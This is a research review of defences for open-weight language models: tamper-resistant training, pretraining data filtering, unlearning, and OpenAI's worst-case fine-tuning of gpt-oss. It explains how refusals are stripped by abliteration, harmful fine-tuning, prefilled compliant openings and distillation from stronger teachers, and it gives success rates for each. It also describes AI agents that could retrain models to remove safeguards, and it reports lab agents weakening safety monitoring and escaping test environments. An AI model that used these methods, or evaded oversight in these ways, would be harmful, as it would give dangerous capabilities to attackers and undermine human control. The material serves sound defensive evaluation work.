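TAR and SEAM both assume the attacker will fine-tune the model. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, tried abliteration instead. They trained their own TAR and SEAM versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, then removed the refusal direction from one layer at a time at three strengths, which gave 96 edited models. The attack counted as successful on a request if any of those models answered it. The table shows attack success before and after the edits on three sets of harmful requests.

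| Defence | BeaverTails | AdvBench | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13% → 85% | 5% → 97% | 7% → 97% |
| SEAM | 2% → 73% | 0% → 96% | 1% → 93% |
| TAR | 5% → 26% | 4% → 62% | 29% → 33% |

SEAM gave almost no protection on two of the three sets. Its trap depends on the attacker following the harmful gradient, and abliteration doesn't follow a gradient. After a single edit chosen in advance, the SEAM model's MMLU score fell only from 63.0% to 61.5%, so the attacker still had a working model.

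TAR did better, and Kuo and colleagues suggest this is because its simulated attacks suppress harmful behaviour more strongly. After abliteration, the TAR model's activations still separated harmful requests from harmless ones more clearly than the SEAM model's did, which fits their explanation but doesn't establish it. They trained TAR against simulated attacks of 4 to 16 steps, whereas the original used 64, so their version may be weaker than the published one.

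TAR's HarmBench result is less reassuring than the small rise suggests. Before any attack, the TAR model already answered 29% of the requests, four times as many as the undefended model. The 33% is also doubtful. In a separate comparison of how many edits an attacker tries, Kuo and colleagues report these rates for TAR on HarmBench:

| Edits tried, chosen at random | Attack success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 30% |
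| 5 | 52% |
| 10 | 59% |
| 20 | 66% |
| All 96 | 77% |

The paper describes both the 33% and the 77% as results of the full search and doesn't explain the difference. The 33% is close to what a single random edit achieves. The 77% is probably the better guide to what someone who can try many edits would achieve, because success rises steadily with the number tried. The two sets of results agree on BeaverTails, where TAR has a large advantage over SEAM.

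A few of the 96 edits can be enough for an attacker. Kuo and colleagues tried the edits on a separate set of requests and kept the best five, which then succeeded on 90% of HarmBench requests against SEAM. An AI modifying the model could make this selection without help, and it could also combine methods. On a smaller Llama with 3 billion parameters, abliteration alone succeeded on 41% of BeaverTails requests against SEAM. Also starting the model's answer with a fixed compliant phrase raised this to 80%.

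### The cost in ordinary usefulness

Part of TAR's resistance may come from damage to the model. Kuo and colleagues measured each version before any attack.

| Defence | MMLU | Similarity to reference answers | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.0% | 31.6 | 0.1% |
| SEAM | 63.0% | 31.3 | 2.6% |
| TAR | 47.4% | 28.9 | 2.4% |

The TAR model lost almost a third of its MMLU score. A model that answers ordinary questions badly is also likely to write lower-quality harmful answers, and some of those would fail to convince a judge. After abliteration, the similarity between the TAR model's answers to everyday instructions and the reference answers fell from 28.9 to 21.6, while the other two models' scores rose slightly. So TAR makes a model without safeguards both harder for an attacker to obtain and less useful, but everyone else who downloads the TAR model also gets a less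 capable model. A developer who wants people to choose its model has little reason to accept such a loss.

### ART: adding abliteration to the training

Kuo and colleagues propose a partial remedy called abliteration-resistant tuning, or ART. It has the same structure as TAR but simulates a different attack. ART computes a refusal direction for every layer, removes each in turn from a copy of the model, and keeps the edit that makes harmful answers most likely. It then computes a weight change that would make those answers less likely in the edited copy and applies that change to the original weights. Further training on refusals keeps the unedited model refusing.

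Developers can add ART to an existing defence. Kuo and colleagues tested such combinations on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct against abliteration and against fine-tuning on 1,000 examples, a tenth of which were harmful.

| Defence | Success of fine-tuning | Success of abliteration |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.6% | 99.0% |
| SEAM | 73.4% | 98.0% |
| TAR | 50.4% | 83.0% |
| ART | 76.8% | 65.0% |
| SEAM and ART | 73.6% | 78.0% |
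| TAR and ART | 43.0% | 67.0% |

ART made abliteration less effective but did nothing against fine-tuning. TAR and ART together gave the best overall protection, but an attacker who picked the more effective attack would still succeed on two thirds of requests.

SEAM did surprisingly badly against fine-tuning here. In Wang and colleagues' own test, where a fifth of the training data was harmful, SEAM kept the harmfulness score at 9.5%, compared with 76.6% for the undefended model. The two tests used different models, training data and judges, and Kuo and colleagues trained for 20 passes. Their success rates also don't show whether the fine-tuned SEAM model lost its other abilities, the loss SEAM relies on.

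TAR's 83% against abliteration is also far above the 26% in the earlier test, although both tests drew requests from the same collection. Kuo and colleagues used a different judge the second time, which may explain much of the gap. The ranking of the defences is therefore more reliable than any single percentage.

On the small Gemma-3-1B, ART cut abliteration's success from 93% to 49%, but it also raised the model's refusal rate on harmless requests from 0% to 11%. ART has been tested only against the kind of edit used in its training, which removes one direction from one layer. Wollschläger and colleagues found several directions that control refusal independently, and nobody has tested whether ART still works when an attacker removes more than one.

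### Why longer training wears defences down

Even a defence that works as intended against fine-tuning may fail if the attack continues long enough. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 15 defences and concluded that each protects a model only against a limited attacker. Some defences train the model to keep refusing after small changes to its weights or activations, but a long attack makes large changes. TAR simulates attacks of 64 steps, but an attacker can take thousands. SEAM makes the gradients on harmful and harmless data point in opposing directions at the released weights, but nothing keeps them opposed once those weights have changed.

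The defender can't solve this just by training for longer, because they have to stop and publish the weights before the attacker decides how long to train.

Zloczower and colleagues tested the idea on six defences, each applied to four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They fine-tuned every defended model with LoRA for three passes over 9,000 harmful examples (3,375 steps), once at each of three learning rates. In all 72 runs, the model was more harmful at the end than at release. The average StrongREJECT score rose by 0.372.

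All 72 runs got worse, though the smallest rise in score was only 0.022. The comparison with undefended models is more useful. After three passes on Llama-3.1-8B at the highest learning rate, the defences had made almost no difference. The six defended models finished with scores between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended one finished at 0.528.

Results elsewhere were more mixed:

- A defence called Vaccine let Llama-2-7B's score rise from 0.013 to 0.393 while its general ability improved from 45.1% to 53.7%, so the attacker gained on both counts.
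- CTRAP, which is meant to make harmful training destroy the model, let Zephyr-7B's score reach 0.521 while its ability fell only from 57.4% to 50.1%.
- VAA kept Zephyr-7B's score below 0.07 throughout, but the defended model's ability was already down to 42.5% at release, compared with 66.4% for the undefended one.
- On Qwen3-8B, VAA's score peaked at 0.363, then fell to 0.241 as the model's ability collapsed from 45.5% to 25.5%.

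VAA on Zephyr is the only clear case of lasting resistance, and the defended model had already lost much of its ability before anyone attacked it. Zloczower and colleagues argue that TAR, SEAM and RepNoise will erode in the same way, but they did not test those defences. TAR's less reliable results at 1,000 steps support their prediction. Each run used a single seed. The attack was ordinary fine-tuning with no search for better settings, so a determined attacker could probably do more.

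### Is it enough to raise the attacker's cost?

The developers of these defences mostly don't claim to have stopped a determined attacker. Tamirisa and colleagues write that TAR increases the initial effort an attack takes, that attackers can eventually get round it, and that it should supplement other protections. Qi and colleagues agree that such defences may still make attacks take more effort in some cases.

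Qi and colleagues compare the problem to rating safes. A TL-15 rating certifies that a safe withstands an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes. The rating covers nothing more, but a buyer who knows this can have a guard come by more often. A developer could make a similarly limited claim, for instance that a model's refusals withstand 500 steps of fine-tuning under stated conditions. The claim would be useful if outside testers confirmed it and people didn't mistake it for general protection.

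The comparison with a safe is imperfect because every burglar has to open the safe again, whereas people can download a model whose safeguards someone else has already removed. An attacker can also switch to a comparable model without tamper resistance.

The cost argument is weaker still when the attacker is an AI agent. The essay *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, which concerns open-weight models and biological weapons, points out that much of the barrier has been the expertise needed to fine-tune a model, notice that an attack has failed and work out what to change. As agents take over this work, the remaining barrier is mostly the price of computing.

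Many of the failures so far came from trying again with another seed, learning rate or edit, which an agent can do repeatedly and cheaply. A defence with an 80% chance of holding against each independent attack would look strong in a small test, but its chance of holding against all of ten attacks is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. An agent that runs ten attacks therefore has an 89% chance of breaking it. Casper and colleagues note that even thousands of fine-tuning steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. At $30 a run, ten runs would cost $300.

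The need for harmful training data might be a more lasting obstacle to tampering, although Casper and colleagues say it's unclear how much of one. It is probably a weak obstacle to removing refusals, which takes little data. It would matter more to someone trying to restore specialised knowledge that a model lacks.

The essay also estimates how much removing a safeguard would have to cost today for the price to stay above $10,000 for three years, while society prepares other defences. Hardware improvements alone make computing about 1.4 times cheaper each year, so the cost today would have to be 1.4³ × $10,000, or about $27,000. If better algorithms also keep cutting costs, removal gets about 4.2 times cheaper each year, and the required cost today rises to about $740,000. The essay puts the current cost of undoing the most durable safeguard it considers, on a model with 7 billion parameters,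 at about $200.

The faster rate is uncertain, because progress in algorithms comes in jumps and may not make fine-tuning cheaper at the same pace as training from scratch. Larger models might also cost more to attack. If the cost is proportional to N^k, where N is the number of parameters, going from 7 billion to 700 billion multiplies it by 100^k. For the cost to rise from $200 to $27,000, k would have to be about 1.07, and for it to reach $740,000, about 1.78. According to the essay, there are no known published measurements of k for any safeguard, and k could be below 1 because larger models need fewer examples to learn something. The falling price of training an equivalent model from scratch also sets a ceiling, because nobody would pay more than that to remove a safeguard.

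These defences could be more useful when nobody is trying to break them. After Tamirisa and colleagues fine-tuned the biosecurity version of TAR on economics texts, its economics score rose from 59.7% to 64.7%, while its score on the restricted biosecurity questions rose only from 28.1% to 30.1%. An agent like Irregular's, which retrains a model to fix an unrelated fault, isn't searching for a way past the safeguard, so modest resistance might be enough to preserve it. Nobody has tested whether such defences preserve refusals when an agent retrains the model.

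Users can also set off the defence by accident. Tamirisa and colleagues warn that a harmless user whose training data happens to include restricted material could end up with a model that performs poorly at everything. This could cause an outage for an organisation that runs several services on one model. But users would notice a model that had stopped working much sooner than one that had stopped refusing harmful requests.

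## Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data

Tamper-resistant training tries to guard what a model has already learned. A developer can instead remove dangerous material from the pretraining data so that the model never learns it. The aim is a model that can't help with a biological weapon, for example, even if it doesn't refuse. An attacker who deleted its refusals would still have to teach it the subject.

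O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) ran the main test of this idea on language models in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained several models from scratch, some with and some without text relevant to biological threats, and then tried to add the missing knowledge.

### How the filter worked

A pretraining set contains hundreds of millions of documents, so the filter had to use little computing on each one. O'Brien and colleagues filtered in two stages. First, a text search looked for terms that Llama 3.3 70B had extracted from 24,453 documents on sensitive biology. More than 90% of the pretraining documents contained too few of these terms to go on to the second stage. There, a small classifier estimated how likely each remaining document was to contain the unwanted material. The text search might flag a notice about covering coughs because it mentions pathogens, but the classifier would let it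 through. Filtering took less than 1% as much computing as training.

The researchers tried a strong and a weak filter. The strong filter skipped the classifier and removed everything the word search caught, which was 8.4% of the pretraining documents and included a good deal of harmless biology. The weak filter added the classifier in the last stage of training, where it removed about half as many documents as the strong filter. Every model had 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on 550 billion tokens. The filtered models were trained on some documents twice to reach that total.

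To measure what the models knew, O'Brien and colleagues used WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test on biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on this test, compared with 25% for random guessing, so the researchers dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In a second version, they never showed the model the options together, and instead compared the probabilities it assigned to each answer. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version. On tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading, they did as well as the unfiltered model.

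### What the filtered models withstood

The researchers then fine-tuned the models on the same 24,453 documents that had supplied the search terms. Each attack made two passes over the documents, covering about 305 million tokens in up to 10,000 steps. The filtered models remained substantially resistant throughout, more than ten times as long as models with the best defences added after pretraining. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text didn't raise the filtered models' scores. An agent like Irregular's, retraining a model to fix an unrelated fault, would therefore be unlikely to restore the knowledge by accident.

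Ten thousand steps is a large number for this field, but *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that one full attack of this kind costs only about $50 in computing. Stronger attacks may also have been possible, since all four runs used the same learning rate, whereas TamperBench searched over many settings.

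O'Brien and colleagues argue that the obstacle to restoring the omitted knowledge is getting the training data, not paying for computing, since someone who can run 100 training steps can almost certainly run thousands more. Creating the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 and took expert help, and a real collection of dangerous instructions might be even harder to assemble.

### Supplying the missing facts in the prompt

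Filtering does not stop a model from using information that someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, then tested models on them with and without the abstract in the prompt. The filtered models did well when they had the abstract. An agent that can search the web could find such material itself, and a more capable AI could supply it without changing the model's weights.

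Circuit breaking, a second defence, trains a model so that harmful text scrambles its activations. Filtered models that also had this training answered poorly even when given an abstract containing the answer. But when the researchers both fine-tuned the models and supplied the abstract, no combination of defences worked.

O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person who can find the right document hardly needs the model. This is persuasive when the person needs one fact from one abstract, but less so when they need to combine many documents and apply them to a particular problem, which is much of what people use capable models for.

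### Why unlearning is weaker

Unlearning tries to reach the same result after pretraining, which is far cheaper than training a new model. A common method, RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning), minimises

|a(x) − cu|² + λ|a(y) − a₀(y)|²

Here x is text on the unwanted subject, y is other text, a is the model's activations, and a₀ is its activations before unlearning. The first part pushes the activations on x towards a vector of length c in a random direction u. The second part keeps the activations on y close to a₀, and λ sets the balance between the two parts.

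Unlearned knowledge usually comes back quickly. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) reports a modest retraining attack on versions of Llama-3.1-8B that had unlearned biology and hacking material. The RMU version regained 27 percentage points of accuracy, and a variant regained 30. Some other versions regained little, but only because unlearning had already badly damaged them. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that the knowledge eventually returns with every method it tested, and that the methods differ only in how fast this happens.

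The attacker does need suitable data. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) found that a few examples from or close to the forgotten subject restored the knowledge fully, while unrelated examples did not. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) reports the best result for the defence. After the attacker retrained a model on two of five forgotten topics for 1,000 steps, the model could answer only 9 of 60 questions on the other three, so relearning some facts needn't bring back the rest. An attacker who has material on all five topics faces a much easier task.

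*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote et al., 2025) shows that a model can behave as if it had never learned something while its weights still make relearning easy. In one experiment, two models were trained to imitate the outputs of a small model that had never seen any Korean. One imitator started from a model that knew Korean, and the other started from random weights. Both ended up behaving almost exactly like the original. When all three were then trained on Korean, the imitator that had once known the language learned it much faster than the other two, which learned at about the same speed.

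This suggests a way to improve unlearning. A developer can unlearn the material, then train a fresh model on the unlearned model's outputs, a process called distillation. Lee and colleagues also tried a cheaper version that damages the old weights instead of discarding them:

new weights = (1 − α) × old weights + αβ × random noise

Distillation then repairs the damaged model. A larger α removes more of what the model knew but makes the repair take longer. At its strongest setting, the method was as resistant as perfect filtering on simple language and arithmetic tasks, and it used 60 to 80% as much computing. The models tested were tiny, with around 100 million parameters.

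### Newer methods and larger models

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and trained models of up to 1.8 billion parameters. With token filtering, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. With document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. Both kinds of filtering had more effect on larger models.

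Filtering's advantage over unlearning depended on the kind of filter. In the largest models, restoring medical knowledge took 13 times as much text after token removal as after the unlearning method RMU. Restoring it after document filtering, the method O'Brien and colleagues used, took only 1.5 times as much text as after RMU.

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) went beyond filtering and trained against the unwanted subject during pretraining. After every 50 ordinary steps on filtered data, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting medical documents. They then measured how much medical text an attacker needed to bring each model level with one trained on unfiltered data.

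| Defence | 113 million parameters | 521 million | 1.03 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering documents | 0.13 million tokens | 0.12 million | 0.10 million |
| Filtering documents, then RMU | 0.17 million | 0.16 million | 0.15 million |
| Filtering tokens | 0.16 million | 0.18 million | 0.23 million |
| Filtering documents and training against medicine | 0.39 million | 1.58 million | 2.09 million |

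At the largest model size, the attack had to be 20 times longer against the new method than against document filtering alone, and this advantage grew with each increase in model size. The attack still required very little compute, since training a model of this size on 2.09 million tokens takes one high-end Nvidia chip less than a minute.

These figures are much smaller than the 305 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, but the two studies measured different things. Glarou and Jaggi stopped counting when the model predicted medical articles as well as an unfiltered one did. A model can probably reach that level largely by learning the vocabulary and style of such articles, whereas WMDP-Bio tests knowledge of particular facts. Glarou and Jaggi also chose the attacker's learning rate to make the attack as short as possible. Their small numbers are still a reason not to assume that filtering in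 general can withstand 10,000 steps of attack.

Maiwald and colleagues, some of them at the UK AI Security Institute, tested filtering in models that work with proteins instead of words. They removed all viral proteins and their close relatives from the training data and trained models with between 8 million and 3 billion parameters. Filtering made the models worse on viral proteins, especially the larger models, and barely changed their performance on other proteins. Fine-tuning on the missing proteins then restored nearly all of the lost performance, at a cost of $47 to $79 for the largest model.

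The cost of tampering did rise with model size, which bears on whether filtering could ever make tampering expensive. The earlier estimate for biological weapons safeguards required k, the exponent linking an attack's cost to a model's size, to be at least 1.07. The ranges reported for these protein models imply a k of 1.5 to 1.9 between 150 million and 650 million parameters, but only 0.7 to 1.2 between 650 million and 3 billion. These figures don't settle the question, because the researchers trained each model only once and the exponent seems to fall as the models grow.

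### Filtering in released models

Several developers already filter dangerous knowledge out of their training data. Maiwald and colleagues list Llama 3 and Gemma 3 among the released language models whose developers used some form of filtering. The developers of two open biological models, Evo 2 and ESM3-open, also left out large sets of viral data. Princeton CITP's *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* reports that in such models the excluded knowledge either could be recovered with minimal effort or had never been fully removed.

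OpenAI filtered hazardous biology out of the pretraining data for its open-weight gpt-oss models, reusing the filters it had built for GPT-4o. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025) reports that OpenAI also cut several biology datasets by about half. Casper and colleagues cite a finding by Wallace's group that the filtering in gpt-oss was ineffective. The model could still learn from the remaining half of those datasets, but outsiders can't tell whether that explains the finding. O'Brien and colleagues complain that no developer that mentions filtering says exactly what it removed, how much, or how it checked the result.

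In Anthropic's *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) removed material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the training data and trained new models on the rest. This cut the models' lead over random guessing on a test of harmful capabilities by 33% with no loss of useful abilities, but two thirds of the lead remained.

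### A stronger model as the teacher

Greater capability helps the modifying model more in undoing filtering than in removing refusals, because a filtered model lacks the dangerous knowledge and has to be taught it. The argument that filtering protects open-weight models assumes that good training data for this is scarce and expensive, but a capable model might be able to write it.

A team of agents could write enough text, since 305 million tokens over two passes is only about 150 million tokens of distinct text. The modifying model could also distil its knowledge into the target by answering many questions and training the target on the answers.

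Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs*, come closest to testing this. They trained open models on a stronger model's answers to harmless questions and measured how much better the open models became at hazardous chemistry. Their measure was

share of the gap recovered = (F − W) / (S − W)

where W is the open model's score before training, F its score afterwards, and S the score of the stronger model with no restrictions. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the teacher, Llama 3.3 70B recovered 39% of the gap. With the later Claude 4 Opus as the teacher, it recovered 71% of the same gap. Training on textbooks, or on the open model's own answers, achieved little or nothing. So the teacher's ability made a large difference, and the gains continued with each new release the researchers tried.

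The students in that experiment were ordinary open models, not ones built to test filtering. They may have already learned some of the relevant chemistry, in which case the experiment's training partly drew out existing knowledge. A model trained on filtered data might learn more slowly.

O'Brien and colleagues had a stronger model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, rewrite the sensitive biology documents with false information. They then trained filtered models on these documents, hoping that misinformed models would be harder to teach the correct information later. The false documents often raised the models' scores on WMDP-Bio. The researchers suspect the text helped the models exploit patterns in the questions, since false documents can't easily teach true facts. Neither team trained a filtered model on a stronger model's correct answers, so their results don't show how quickly such training would undo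 the filtering.

Distilling the missing knowledge into the model may be difficult. Distillation passes on only what the teacher's outputs contain, as Lee and colleagues showed with Korean, so the teacher must have learned the material and not refuse to write it down. Its outputs must also be correct. In laboratory work, one wrong solvent or temperature can ruin a procedure, and a model can't check most such details without a laboratory. When Kaunismaa and colleagues planted mistakes in good answers, a strong model that compared the answers in detail detected only about half of the mistakes. Today's models would probably detect more.

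Someone with access to a knowledgeable teacher model that answers dangerous questions would often have no need for the filtered model. They might still retrain it because access to the teacher may be temporary, expensive or closely watched, whereas they could keep a retrained open-weight model permanently, use it privately and copy it freely. Kaunismaa's result also shows that a teacher that refuses dangerous requests can still be useful, because its harmless answers were enough to close part of the gap. Filtering therefore works best against attackers who have no better model to learn from, and it works less well as more capable models become available.

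### Facts, skills and dispositions

Casper and colleagues conclude from the studies so far that filtering works best when a developer removes a whole field of science or engineering. It has not had a lasting effect when developers removed only a niche topic, removed toxic text to make models less toxic, or removed examples of harmful compliance to make models refuse.

O'Brien and colleagues tested another group's models, trained on data filtered for toxic and harmful content, and found that these did not consistently resist fine-tuning any better than models trained on unfiltered data. Their explanation is that a precise scientific fact appears in only a few documents, so a model that hasn't seen them can't state it. A disposition such as rudeness, or a readiness to go along with harmful requests, doesn't depend on any precise fact, so a model can pick it up from almost anywhere. The same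 reasoning suggests that removing stories about liars would not make a model honest, though none of these experiments tested honesty.

General skills pose a different problem from dangerous knowledge, because a model that can find and fix a flaw in a program has most of what it needs to exploit one. A developer can't remove the ability to exploit flaws without damaging the ability to fix them. Casper and colleagues list this as an open question. Evidence from biology is of little use for a model like GLM-5.3, where the main concern is hacking.

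Filtering also doesn't replace refusals, since a model that knows nothing about a subject may still make something up. Rathi and Radford's models gave confident and false medical advice, for instance that dry lips can be a symptom of cancer, when developers would want them to decline. The models trained with token removal learned to refuse medical questions at about twice the rate of the unfiltered model. Those trained on filtered documents refused harmless questions almost as often as medical ones.

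A very capable model might also work out missing facts from the ones that remain. Maiwald and colleagues found mixed evidence of this in protein models. Removing one family of viruses from the training data mostly hurt performance on that family, so the models were not simply filling the gap from related data. But fine-tuning the filtered 3-billion-parameter model on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins, which the filter had allowed all along, improved its predictions about mutations in viral proteins, recovering 63% of the performance lost to filtering. The unfiltered model also improved with the same training and stayed ahead.

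## What follows for releasing, hosting and securing models

Most safeguards work only while the developer controls the copy of the model people are using. The table compares five situations that matter for releasing, hosting or securing a model.

| Access | Who could modify the model | Safeguards that remain | Does a stronger modifying model change the outcome? | Can the change be reversed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
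| Prompts only | Nobody, though any user or agent can try to jailbreak it | Refusals, filters, account closures | Often, but a small model trained for the job can also succeed | Yes, a jailbreak ends with the conversation |
| Fine-tuning service | Any customer, through the provider | Data screening, output filters, the provider's choice of training method | Perhaps a little, in getting past the screening | Yes, the provider can delete the tuned version |
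| Downloaded weights | Anyone with suitable hardware | Gaps in the model's knowledge, if the developer filtered its data well | Hardly at all for refusals, more for teaching missing knowledge | No, because nobody can recall the copies |
| Self-hosted agent with training tools | The agent, as well as staff | Access permissions, approvals | Probably, since capable agents finish more of the retraining they start | Yes, if someone kept the old weights and notices the change |
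| Agents inside a laboratory | Any agent that can reach the weights and training code | Access permissions, monitoring, staff review | Probably a great deal, but nobody has published a test | Yes, unless a copy has left the company |

To reverse a change, the hosting organisation must have kept the old weights and must notice that something is wrong. Noticing is harder, because nobody has a reason to investigate a model that does its job better after an update.

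The last row has the least evidence behind it. AI labs use agents to write code and run experiments, so some of those agents may be able to access unreleased models. OpenAI reported in October 2026 that some of its agents had weakened its safety monitoring. *AI labs are facing an agent control problem* (Sabin, 2026) reports that labs can no longer guarantee that agents will stay inside their test environments. Neither report is evidence that agents have retrained a lab's models to remove their refusals. But a lab that relies on monitoring to catch such retraining has to ensure that agents can't tamper with the monitoring.

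### How OpenAI attacked gpt-oss before releasing it

Before a company publishes a model's weights, it needs to know what other people could turn the model into. OpenAI tried to learn this before it released gpt-oss in August 2025. Developers of earlier open-weight models had usually reported how often the model refused unsafe prompts. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that refusal rates describe only the released version, which a determined attacker would change. They therefore attacked the larger gpt-oss model, gpt-oss-120b, themselves.

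One threat model is an attacker with machine-learning expertise, good training software, specialist data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars. This attacker could do a lot of further training on an existing model but could not build a comparable one from scratch.

Wallace and colleagues first removed the model's refusals, using reinforcement learning that rewarded it for complying with unsafe prompts. After modest tuning of the settings, the refusal rate was close to 0% and the model's general ability was intact.

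They then trained the model to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking. For biology, they gave it a web browser and trained it on public and internal datasets. They also had o3, a stronger OpenAI model, insert errors into published laboratory protocols, and trained gpt-oss to find them. For hacking, they gave it a terminal with security tools and 264 capture-the-flag challenges, exercises in which the solver breaks into a program or system to find hidden text. They did not test a third danger that OpenAI tracks, AI that improves itself, because they thought the model was far from that level and that fine-tuning was unlikely to bring it much closer.

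Under OpenAI's safety policy, a model reaches the High danger level in biology if it gives novices meaningful help to create known biological threats. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below that level, so o3 was the main model used for comparison. The biology tests also included the open-weight models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

| Test | Result for gpt-oss after the malicious training |
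|---|---|
| Written answers about the stages of a biological attack | Above the expert baseline of about 20% (the released version scored 0 because it refused) |
| Practical biology knowledge that is hard to look up | One point above o3 |
| Finding mistakes in laboratory protocols | Below o3 and below the expert baseline of 54% |
| Four outside biology tests, run with the non-profit SecureBio | About level with o3 on average, and 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1 |
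| Professional-level hacking challenges | Slightly better than before, within the margin of error, and below o3 |
| Attacks on five simulated networks | 0% without hints, the same as o3 |

The biology training worked mainly because the model stopped refusing and learned to use the browser. Neither change helped with hacking. The original gpt-oss had never refused the hacking tests, and the trained model didn't try to browse in 74% of attempts. Most of its failures came from general weaknesses as an agent, such as wasting time on slow commands or giving up too early on a good approach. Wallace and colleagues also tried training it on successful solutions by a forerunner of o3, and having it choose the best of several possible next steps. Neither method added more than four percentage points.

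Repeated attempts would help an attacker, but only slowly. The model would need an estimated 367 tries per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. An attacker could make that many while searching open-source code for flaws, but probably not while trying to stay unnoticed on a live system.

OpenAI released the weights partly because of these results. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a little to the biological ability available from open models but would not substantially advance it. On most of the biology tests, an existing open-weight model scored about as well as the released gpt-oss. The exception was a new test built from laboratory protocols that could not be found online, on which gpt-oss beat the other open models even before the malicious training.

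### Objections to the gpt-oss study

This test was much more serious than counting refusals, and it assumed an attacker far better equipped than most people who strip safety training from models. The doubts are mostly about the conclusion that the added risk was small.

OpenAI was judging its own model by its own standard. Only weeks earlier, it had treated another of its models, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology. A model that scores slightly below o3 is below the High threshold, but the published scores don't show by how much.

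The attack also did not include training the model on the biology documents OpenAI had filtered out, which Wallace and colleagues acknowledge might have produced further gains. To look for signs that the missing data mattered, they compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose developers had not cut its biology data in the same way. After they removed o4-mini's refusals, gpt-oss did about as well as o4-mini on biology. Casper and colleagues cite this as evidence that the filtering was ineffective. Wallace and colleagues suggest a more hopeful reading, that an attacker might not gain much quickly by adding more biology text. The result is compatible with both readings, and only training on the filtered-out documents would distinguish between them.

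On the other hand, the researchers probably overstated how much gpt-oss added, because they did not give the rival open models the same malicious training.

The comparison with existing open models is the weakest part of the argument for release, because each release raises the baseline for the next. If developers may publish any model up to 3 points more dangerous than the best one already available, ten releases could raise the level of danger by 30 points without any breaking the rule. Wallace and colleagues recognise this problem and advise developers to also consider the absolute risk.

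### Whether the estimate still holds

The gpt-oss study estimated what a skilled team could do with mid-2025 methods. The weights have not changed since then, but the tools for modifying them have improved.

Better teacher models are one reason to expect a higher ceiling today. Wallace and colleagues used o3 to write some of their training exercises, and much stronger models now exist. In Kaunismaa and colleagues' chemistry experiment, the open model gained far more from the more capable teacher. But a better teacher doesn't always help, because solutions from the forerunner of o3 did not improve gpt-oss's hacking. That teacher may have been too close to gpt-oss in ability, or gpt-oss may have lacked the general skill to use the solutions.

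GLM-5.3 shows how much further training can add to a model that is already public. Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.2 in June 2026, then built GLM-5.3 on the same base. "Scaling post-training is all we did for GLM-5.3," the company wrote, according to *GLM-5.3: How Chinese labs keep stride with the frontier*. Vonk (2026) reports in *Open weights, no brakes* that, in Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.2 scored zero on 100 tasks that required taking full control of a program. GLM-5.3 scored 4%, close to the 6% for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had judged too dangerous for general release.

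A safety test of GLM-5.2 in June would have missed that ability. But Z.ai made the improvement itself, with its own data, staff and computing, and may have spent far more than Wallace's imagined attacker would. The comparison therefore shows that later training can produce large gains, but not that outsiders can get them cheaply.

Even if the maximum harm an attacker could do with gpt-oss has not increased, more people can now cause it. The 2025 study assumed an attacker with rare expertise, but PostTrainBench showed that agents can now do much of the work that required it. A worst-case test estimates how much harm one capable attacker could do, so it doesn't account for the growing number of such attackers as agents supply the expertise.

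This matters less for gpt-oss than for a new release, because an attacker starting today would more likely choose GLM-5.3 or another recent model. A developer about to publish a leading model needs it to pass the test with a margin for what better teachers and training methods could add while people are still using the weights. Nobody has a reliable way to calculate that margin. Developers can repeat the test whenever a much stronger model appears, but if the old weights fail, they can only warn people.

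### Screening customers and their data

Hosted models have protections that a downloaded copy lacks. *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting by *MIT Technology Review*, describes how Anthropic automatically screens requests to its models for signs of hacking or biological weapons work and can close accounts. These measures can make a large difference. Fasano and colleagues found that the simple techniques that got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in most of their tests did not work on Claude models with their safeguards on. However, Anthropic was testing its own product and tried only simple techniques.

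Fine-tuning services need additional checks because a jailbreak-tuned model can pass a test that uses only ordinary harmful prompts. A better test would add to those prompts the phrases and formats that recur in the customer's training data, since any of them could be the jailbreak's trigger. A capable AI doing the fine-tuning could respond by varying the trigger, but the provider would still have its filter on the finished model's outputs.

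### Protecting weights from theft and tampering

Someone who steals the weights of a closed model can do everything to it that the holder of an open-weight model can.

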